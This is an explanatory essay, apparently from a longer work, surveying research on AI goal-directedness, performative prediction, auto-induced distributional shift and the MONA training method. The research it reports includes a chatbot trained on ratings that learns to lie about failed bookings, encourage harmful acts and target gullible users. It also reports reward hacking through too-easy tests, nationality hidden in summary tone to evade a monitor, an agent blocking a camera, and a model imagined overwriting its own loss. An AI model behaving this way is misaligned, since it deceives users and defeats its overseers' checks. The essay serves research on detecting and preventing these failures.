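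When the test includes the creation process, a person who searched a riverbank for a rock to fit the pipe passes together with the rock, even though the rock is no different from one that rolled in by accident. This is the correct result, because the person aimed to block the pipe, and it only causes confusion if the claim doesn't say which system it is about. If a recommender adapts to how posts affect people while it is running, a change in people could alter its recommendations the same day, but if only its training process adapts, the recommendations will stay the same until the engineers retrain it.

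The verdict also depends on which variables the graph includes. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are then correct or incorrect:

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
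| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Kenton and colleagues do not think these results contradict each other. Someone who leaves out the blueprint can still be right that a decision to make this kind of thermometer was aimed at correct readings.

Some graphs are wrong, however. Many learning systems have a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor", which chooses actions based on those predictions. If a modeller treats only the critic as an agent, its goal is to predict accurately, and the graph shows no incentive to influence the world, even though the whole system acts to get reward. Kenton and colleagues' procedure avoids this mistake by identifying both the actor and the critic as agents. A less detailed graph that treats the two as one agent also shows the incentive to influence the world.

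Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency and identify four choices that an observer has to make:

- where the boundary between the system and its surroundings lies
- which causal variables determine whether the system is the source of its actions
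- which goals count as meaningful, since one could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock
- which changes in behaviour count as adaptation

The last choice determines whether the language model with the backwards valve is adaptive. It is if any response to new input counts as adapting, but not if the rule that maps inputs to outputs has to change. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and the question of how to choose a frame to later work.

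A measurement can depend on a frame of reference and still be useful. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but pedestrians care about its speed relative to the road. Similarly, someone who worries that a recommender is changing people's opinions has already chosen opinions as the variable to test, but the result of the experiment isn't up to them. The worry doesn't settle whether to include the training process, because both the running system and its training could do harm. It makes sense to test both and report the results separately.

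### Judging from behaviour alone

Kenton and colleagues' test requires someone to change the effects of a system's actions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, need only a record of what the system did. They compare two ways to describe it. A "device" is a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for that goal. Each starts with a probability of one half, and then

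P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)),

where M is the probability that each type of description gives to the observed behaviour. In the most general version, shorter descriptions have a higher probability to begin with. The method therefore favours whichever description compresses the behaviour more.

Orseau and colleagues tried a simplified version on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons:

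- When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device.
- When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent.
- When it reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, although 36 would have been enough, the odds were nearly 100,000 to one that it was an agent. The balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours.
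- When it moved at random for 100 steps, it had a 92% probability of being a device.

The thermostat is a borderline case for them, because "heat when it is below 20" is about as short as "keep the room close to 20". A clearer case is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, which can play well by reacting to the current position without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device would take a huge list of weights, but its goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words.

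Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the method. A single choice between two options is too short to compress, so the method cannot recognise the mouse as an agent. The method also considers only what a system did, so it may mistake accidental success for a goal. They give the rock in the pipe as an example, but "it stays where it is" is at least as short as any description of the rock's goal. The second objection is stronger for a complicated machine that happens to do exactly what some simple goal would require.

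| System | Adapts on its own? | Adapts together with what made it? | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that fell into the pipe | No | No | Device |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | About equal |
| AlphaGo's frozen policy network | No | Yes | Agent |

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn a similar idea into a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. Their mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, doesn't slip, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal is therefore 80% towards the cheese. With natural logarithms, the mouse's score is

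0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location perfectly predicts its behaviour.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such score can be objective. In some of their counterexamples, no action does better than any other, so nobody can tell random behaviour from optimal behaviour. One involves a stone that "craves" cheese but cannot move, and another a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' formula handles these cases by giving them a score of zero, because when every action is equally good for a goal, knowing the goal doesn't help predict which one the agent will take.

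Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food. Suppose a bell always hangs above the cheese. A mouse that goes to the cheese also goes to the bell, so it gets the same score for both goals, and we can't tell from the score which one is the side effect. We could find out by moving the bell to the other side, if the mouse has time to learn about the move. Experiments like this can rule out rival goals, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

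Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that most of these methods consider a single agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best choice depends on the other's, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A low score may mean that a system lacks ability, not that it lacks a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

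goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if those abilities are poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure any block any number of times, but the readings are noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block this is 0.8 cm, and averaging four readings reduces it to 0.4 cm. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, which shows how well it can measure. They then simulate the towers it would build if it measured that well during the whole task.

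Two randomly chosen blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring ability would allow it to average 16.8 cm, and its towers actually average 16.2 cm, its score is 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67. (Apart from the 15 cm, these figures are invented.)

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. The researchers ran each model 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a further task, it had to build those towers while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia appeared 20% of the time.

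Most of the models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and even they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measuring, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, more than any block's real height. In another run, with four blocks, it measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the tallest tower possible.

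The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. A model could also score high without fully succeeding. No model could build the two equal towers perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. The researchers also checked whether long conversations hurt performance. Length was not the main cause, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers took them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

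Encouragement had a modest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

These scores concern only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be careless about the tower, or it may be trying to be brief. One way to find out, suggested by Kenton and colleagues' approach, is to let a single command return the average of ten readings and see whether the model uses it.

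## Systems meant only to respond, and how training can make them shape their inputs

Many AI systems are built to predict things, such as which link someone will click, whether a borrower will repay or which word comes next. Their designers want them to respond to the world without shaping it, as a weather forecaster does. But a predictor can also score well when its predictions influence the world in ways that make them come true. Whether it learns to exploit this depends on how its designers train it.

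### A false forecast that scores better than an honest one

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, in which so many customers withdraw their money at once that the bank cannot pay them all. A high forecast frightens readers into withdrawing. If the newspaper publishes the probability p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

The only forecast that is still true after publication is 0.4, because f(0.4) = 0.4. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

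The newspaper scores its forecaster by squared error, which is (1 − p)² if there is a run and p² if there isn't. The expected error is

f(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − f(p)) × p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

| Forecast | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The forecaster does best by announcing that a run is impossible, although there is then a 20% chance of one. We can see why by splitting the error into two parts:

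expected error = f(1 − f) + (p − f)².

The first part measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The honest forecast has an error of 0.24 + 0. The false one has an error of 0.16 + 0.04, because being wrong adds 0.04 but making the event easier to predict removes 0.08.

Here the false forecast happens to protect the bank. If readers were slightly more nervous, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the expected error would be 0.3 − 0.1p. The forecaster would then minimize expected error by predicting that a run was certain, which would raise the true chance of a run to 80%, whereas the honest forecast would be 60%.

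Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, as long as the report cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop that condition in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They prove that under any smooth, strictly proper rule, and mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the possible range. The result covers the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models. With that score, the best forecast in the first bank example is about 0.18, although the true chance is then about 0.29.

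A better scoring rule helps only when an event has two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues can then bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like, but only with rules that make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. No proper scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes. In their simulations with five outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a two-outcome model that also allows for audits.

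Even an honest forecaster can have a choice between futures, because more than one forecast can come true. In a bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, which uses a different formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. The expected squared error is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so a forecaster that only minimized this error would have no reason to choose the forecast under which the bank probably survives.

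### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave machine learning a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. One of their examples is a bank that judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, D(θ) for the data that result from using it, and ℓ for its loss, or error. They define two standards:

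- A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ*), the data that θ* itself brings about.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when we judge each model on its own data, D(θ).

In the first bank example, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains the difference in terms of hindsight. Stability depends on how well a predictor did on the data it caused, while optimality also depends on how well a different predictor would have done on the data it would have caused.

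Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models. If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 0, it finds that runs happen 20% of the time and changes its forecast to 0.2. Runs then happen 30% of the time, so it changes the forecast to 0.3, then 0.35, and so on towards 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to the model. With squared error and a single forecast, the true chance of a run must change by less than the forecast does. Otherwise, retraining can cycle. If any forecast of at least 0.5 prevented a run and any lower forecast guaranteed one, the newspaper would alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

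Retraining reaches 0.4 rather than 0 because it takes each batch of data as given. We can check this by changing how strongly readers respond while keeping the true chance at 0.4 when the forecast is 0.4. The stable forecast stays at 0.4, but the optimal forecast changes. It is 0.4 if readers ignore the newspaper, 0.35 if each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the true chance, and 0 if it adds half a point. Only the optimal forecaster adapts to its own influence, which the previous section used as the sign of goal-directed influence.

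Stability does not guarantee a good result, though. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can settle on the model with the highest loss when each model is judged on the data it produces. In the bank example, if f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, retraining leads to a forecast of 0.5, with an expected error of 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 each have an error of only 0.20. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable losses, the gap between the stable model and the model with the lowest loss on its own data shrinks in proportion to the strength of the predictions' effect.

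Stable predictions can also have large effects. Publishing 0.4 makes a run twice as likely as publishing 0 does. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can actively shape its data and still make predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes. Good accuracy is therefore no evidence that a predictor doesn't affect what it predicts.

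### Why step-by-step training ignores later data

Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Partial Agency* asks why ordinary training would produce systems that optimise through one channel and not another. Suppose a neural network has the loss L(θ, φ), where θ is the network's weights in their role of answering the present question and φ is the same weights in their role of influencing later questions. The two are always equal, so a full optimiser would take both roles into account. Training that treats φ as constant while adjusting θ, as retraining treated the newspaper's data, optimises only the first channel.

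Demski argues that training a network to predict does this by default:

1. The network answers one question at a time, and training adjusts it according to its error on that question.
2. Suppose the network could make the second question easier by giving a slightly worse answer to the first.
3. After the first question, training weakens the parts of the network that produced the worse answer.
4. After the second question, training strengthens the parts that produced the good answer, which need not be the parts that made the question easy.
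5. Parts that benefit from the easier question without helping to create it therefore do best, and the manipulation dies out.

Suppose the manipulation loses 1 point on the first question and gains 5 on the second. A part of the network that both manipulates and exploits the result gains 4 points, while a part that only exploits it gains 5. The second kind, which Demski calls "parasites", therefore displaces the first until no part manipulates. The network as a whole would have been better off by 4 points with the manipulation, just as the ten short-term residents of a house would all gain from insulation that none of them would buy alone.

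Manipulation could survive if the same part happened to both create the easy question and exploit it, but Demski thinks this would be fragile because other parts able to give the easy answer would share the credit.

Reinforcement learning differs at the fourth step. It explicitly credits an action with the rewards that follow, so a part that loses 1 now and causes a gain of 5 later gets credit for both the loss and the gain. Even then, a system can learn a task only by repeating it, and effects outside the repeated episode earn no credit. Demski concludes that all learning is probably myopic to some extent, and that a system that optimises through every channel is harder to produce than people assume.

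One commenter thought the effect came from treating each example as an independent draw from the same source, since a learner that assumes this cannot represent the influence of one answer on the next question. Demski replied that the argument also applies to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis and makes no such assumption. A hypothesis with enough weight could give answers that made later data easier to predict, but those answers would be less accurate. Hypotheses with little weight would predict the easier data equally well without losing accuracy, and they would gain weight until the manipulative hypothesis no longer controlled the answers.

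The argument is informal, and Demski asks whether anyone can formalise it. It is also about what training rewards, so it leaves open what a trained network might pursue. Demski notes that if a network learned to search for ways to meet its own objective, it could give short-sighted answers throughout training while valuing something in the longer term.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai replied that a predictor could be myopic and still change the world to fit its answer. Training might produce a network that searches for ways to minimize its loss, understood as a number stored in the computer's memory. For a long time, the easiest way to lower that number would be to answer well. But a network that was capable enough might output text that exploits a flaw in the software reading its answers, allowing it to take over the computer and overwrite the number. Doing this would lower its loss on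 the current question, so withholding credit for later questions would not prevent it.

The discussion that followed turned on which objectives a network is likely to learn:

- One commenter expected networks to learn simple objectives that they can define in terms of their inputs. Evolution gave animals an aversion to pain, not a desire to spread their DNA, and caring about a place in memory seems similarly complicated.
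- The rejoinder was that simple objectives would not achieve as low a loss on varied enough data, so with enough training the network might end up caring about the memory after all.
- Another commenter suggested that the objective could drift. A network that aims at accurate answers may later learn that its computer stores the correct answers in memory. The two always agree during training, so it might transfer its goal from one to the other, even after training has ended.

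Demski agreed with Dai that myopia is probably a weaker condition than changing only one's beliefs to fit the world. This seems right. The false bank forecast involves only one question, so a forecaster could learn to publish it without planning ahead if its training compared the scores of different published forecasts. A short horizon is therefore not enough to prevent manipulation within a single step.

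A commenter also suggested that evolutionary algorithms, which copy and alter whole networks according to how well they perform, might favour networks that make later questions easier, but withdrew the argument. Experiments published the next year tested a closely related method.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave the name "auto-induced distributional shift" to changes in a learning system's inputs that its own outputs cause. Such shifts can be desirable, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions works well and so reduces the number of collisions it encounters. But a news service that makes its readers more predictable in order to predict them better has changed the task it was supposed to solve.

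Krueger and colleagues distinguish three stages of an incentive. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed if a learner with enough ability and training would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. Designers often rely on incentives staying hidden without noticing that they do, so a harmless-looking change to the training method could reveal one. To detect revealed incentives, they built two environments so simple that a learner would probably pursue any incentive its training revealed.

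In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. Predicting just over 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 now, but lowers it by 1 at the next step if the other number would otherwise have a variance of 1. The learner fails the test if it accepts the larger error now to reduce the later one.

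The reward test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 now and loses 1 at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The experimenters set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to defect. Cooperating counted as failure because it showed that the agent was acting on an effect its designers meant it to ignore.

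### How an outer loop reveals the incentive

Learners trained by plain methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly alters settings such as how fast they learn. Many learners now failed, although each still learned from the same short-sighted score. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals between rounds of selection.

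Demski's argument helps explain this. The outer loop copies or discards the whole learner instead of giving credit to separate parts of the network. The learner stays in its own environment, so it benefits from its own earlier actions. Parasites inside the network no longer matter, because they survive or disappear with the part that manipulates.

Selection can have this effect even when it is based on a single step. Krueger and colleagues consider five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over another agent. The copy earns 0.5 at its first step because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original now earns −0.5. Soon both agents have also defected on the previous step, so they earn −0.5 each, while the cooperators still earn 0. If we continue the example by the same rules, the outer loop eventually replaces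 both defectors with cooperators.

The outer loop therefore exploits a correlation as well as a longer timescale. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it tends to have a higher reward. Two further experiments separated these explanations. In one, the outer loop was a reinforcement learner that maximised total reward over each interval. It revealed the incentive only when the interval was longer than one step, as we would expect if it worked through the longer timescale.

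The other experiment used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and had no outer loop. The agent did not look ahead, and it took a random action 10% of the time. If its previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −0.5. But the agent tends to repeat its previous action, so most of its defections follow defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperative actions follow cooperation and earn 0. The estimated values of the two actions can then stay close. In 3 of the 5 runs that Krueger and colleagues show first, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

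The failure was less common than those five runs suggest, occurring in 10 of 30 runs. It also depended on a special start, in which the agent had one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and its first step followed cooperation. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. The failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, so they were not just a brief phase.

### Rotating learners between environments

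Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit at the next step goes to whichever learner takes its place. Because this raises a rival's score, selection stops favouring cooperation, and what Demski calls parasites return.

In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of plain training, and no Q-learning agent ended up cooperating most of the time. Swapping worked less well for small populations with frequent selection. With ten learners and selection at every step, up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

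The remedy failed in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrived, a small neural network predicted which type of article the user would click, and the service put an article at the top of the page. The user then became more or less loyal to the service depending on their interest in the top article, and their interest in its topic always grew. The experimenters had built the environment so that every recommender changed its users to some extent, and they wanted to know whether the outer loop would increase the change.

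In a comparison of 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, population-based training raised accuracy faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and their interests changed more overall. In a typical run, almost all the remaining users were of a single type after a few hundred steps.

When Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy, the outer loop caused more shift than plain training above 60% accuracy and less below it. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. But a more uniform audience is also easier to predict, so the shift may have caused some of the high accuracy. The results also depended on the mix of users changing faster than users' interests.

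Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here, and it made plain recommenders learn more slowly. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies of the environment drifting apart. Very different audiences need different policies, so the copies no longer present the learner with the same task. Real audiences also differ from each other, so this failure matters more than the success in the two simple tests.

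### Recommenders that plan ahead

Krueger and colleagues had tried to keep their recommender short-sighted. Many companies have since done the opposite, using reinforcement learning to increase users' long-term engagement. This lets the algorithm plan for changes in users' preferences.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) simulated a service that recommends political content. A Q-learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because polarised users clicked on its later recommendations more often.

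Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wanted companies to be able to predict such changes before they put a recommender into use. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns how their preferences develop.
2. Use the model to simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a new recommender.
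3. Compare the result with changes that seem safe, such as those that would happen if the service recommended items at random.

The comparison measures how much users would enjoy the chosen items if their preferences had developed in the safe way. A recommender scores badly if it gets high engagement only from preferences it has created. In a simulated environment, the recommender trained by reinforcement learning scored 35% worse than a myopic one. The myopic recommender scored 40% worse than one that Carroll and colleagues trained with a penalty for causing unsafe changes.

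The second gap shows that myopia has limits, because the myopic recommender also pushed users' preferences towards one spot, though less strongly. This was a side effect, since the push didn't help the recommender meet its own objective. A myopic recommender may satisfy a designer who wants to prevent manipulation, but a designer who wants users' preferences to develop freely has to measure the changes directly. The penalty also applies to harmless or welcome changes that nobody thought to list as safe.

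### Language models trained on users' approval

Users can rate a chatbot's replies with a thumbs up or down. These ratings are free for the developer and show what people like, but a chatbot that learns from them can also influence the people who give them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such a chatbot learns. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had it talk with users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained it on the ratings.

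The conversations were of four kinds, and the model learned a harmful strategy in each:

- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, liked being encouraged, and the model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful and would enjoy it in the short term if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks, so that they would try it and give better ratings later.
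- Users asked political questions that gave away their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Only the third clearly involves shaping the environment, because the model changed what the user did, which changed the conditions for the next rating. A user who already wants encouragement rewards it immediately, so the model can learn to give it without changing the user's mind or considering effects beyond a single reply.

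Not all users reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first experiment with only a small share of users who did. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information, and gave them harmful advice while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the background information did not say that these users were gullible.

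Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the behaviour. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task it mainly changed the model's strategy. Instead of lying about bookings, the model steered users away from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch. On public tests for flattery and toxic language, a model trained with a user population that was 2% susceptible looked no worse than the original.

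Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviours. All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call some of their reactions unrealistic, especially in the third task. For evidence from people, they cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human evaluations led models to mislead the evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to show whether longer planning makes manipulation worse.

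### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

If an agent learns to manipulate because training credits it with later rewards, designers can stop giving that credit. An agent trained in this way might never learn to do anything useful that takes several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, from Google DeepMind, propose a way round this problem. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, has the agent choose the action that maximises

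immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can act with the future in mind because the overseer has looked ahead, much as the two-row table for insulating a house stored someone else's calculation. But the agent gains nothing from a plan whose later steps the overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues show that the agent has no control incentive on any state or reward after the present step.

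They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, giving both methods the same rewards in the first two.

In the first task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. It earned reward for writing correct tests and then for passing them. Ordinary training led it to write correct tests that were far too easy, so poor programs passed. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. The experimenters had told the model at the start to be a "bad programmer", to leave room for training to improve it.

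In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewrite alone. The experimenters arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided mentioning it, but described the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, then used the tone to decide. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on an application, this model's decisions changed, but the MONA model's did not.

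In the third task, set on a small grid, an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 at every step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to earn the reward only once. With a long planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. With MONA's horizon of one step, it pushed in one box without blocking the camera. When the experimenters added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task well but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

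MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model complete the second step and used the result as the approval for the first. The model again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to it. If the overseer let every action play out in the real world and based approval on the full result, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

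MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. An agent could also mislead the overseer about the action it is taking now, which is close to Wei Dai's objection. Nor would MONA stop a chatbot from giving users encouragement that they reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA could also prevent brilliant plans that no human would recognise as good, and they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

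Krueger and colleagues' results suggest another risk. If a developer trained many MONA agents and kept those with the best final outcomes, that selection would be an outer loop that could favour the long plans each agent's training had not rewarded.

### What is known in 2026

Researchers now think that predictions commonly influence their own data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, states that this happens whenever a model makes predictions about people. In medicine this influence is often the purpose, since doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), says the field aims to find algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. Both the honest forecast of 0.4 and the false forecast of 0 meet that aim, so designers still have to decide which kind of success they want.

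The evidence that training can teach systems to exploit this influence comes from proofs and from experiments in artificial settings. Krueger et al., Carroll et al., and Williams et al. all simulated their users. Their results show that particular training methods can produce the behaviour, but not how often it occurs in products that people use.

The main open problem in prevention is where good approval would come from. Heath (2026) returned to the camera task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original MONA team's published data for a neural network agent, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and did the task as intended in 7.7%. After training with MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Perfect approval is possible on a small grid because someone can calculate the right action in every situation, but a real overseer would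 have to estimate it.

Heath therefore replaced the perfect approval with models that had learned to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the trick. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's longest runs had 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agents had probably not learned enough to do either the task or the trick. Because the trick is harder than the task, an agent that cannot yet do the task is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

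## Judging when an AI system has begun to act on its environment in unintended ways

In the camera task, the experimenters had built the grid themselves and knew which behaviour was the trick. People who put an AI system to work usually have only a record of what it did. To conclude from that record that the system has begun to act on its surroundings in a way nobody intended, they need four findings:

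1. Access: the system's outputs reach the thing that changed.
2. Capability: the outputs can bring about the change.
3. Goal-directed influence: the system produces these outputs because of the change, and would act differently if they affected it differently.
4. Lack of intent: the people who designed the system or set it to work did not mean it to do this.

Suppose the owner of the heated house starts asking a chatbot for advice. A few months later she keeps the house at 23 degrees instead of 20 and consults the chatbot every day. The chatbot has access because she reads its answers. Comparing her with owners who received different answers would show whether the advice made her turn up the heating. For the third finding, we would need to know whether the chatbot would have advised her differently if people in warm houses asked fewer questions. The fourth depends on what its developer intended,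 and the developer may have wanted her to use it more.

Activity logs can show what an AI system had access to. A change in the environment is good evidence that the system was able to cause it, if we can rule out other causes. Instructions written beforehand show what the people who wrote them intended. It is harder to establish whether the system was aiming at the change. Without an experiment that changes what the system's actions do, or what it believes they do, an observer has to judge from the details of its behaviour.

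Many worrying acts have a simpler explanation than environment-shaping, in which a system changes the conditions for later choices. The system may have made an error, such as losing track of an instruction, or it may have done more than anyone allowed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a classification of failures in work delegated to agents, has a category for such excess initiative, which includes changing files or installing things outside the agreed scope. The change may also be a side effect of something else the system was doing. Only some of the remaining cases involve environment-shaping.

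### How outputs become later inputs

Imagine a language model with frozen weights that answers questions from strangers, each in a new conversation. Its answer to one person has no effect on the next question, as in a contextual bandit. Then its developer gives it a memory. Write q for the question, m for the stored notes, π for the model's fixed rule and g for the procedure that updates the notes:

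answer(t) = π(q(t), m(t))

m(t + 1) = g(m(t), answer(t))

The answer now affects the memory m(t + 1), which is part of the next input. The model's action therefore influences its next state, as in a Markov decision process but not in a bandit, even though the model has not been retrained. If the model records that a user dislikes warnings, that note can affect every later answer to that user, whether or not the note is true.

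The loop can also run through tools and shared files, not just the notes. An agent that edits a file may read it again later, and so may another agent. The cart that kept its one bit of memory in the environment worked the same way. Training can teach a system to exploit such a loop, but the loop only requires a place to write and a later chance to read what was written.

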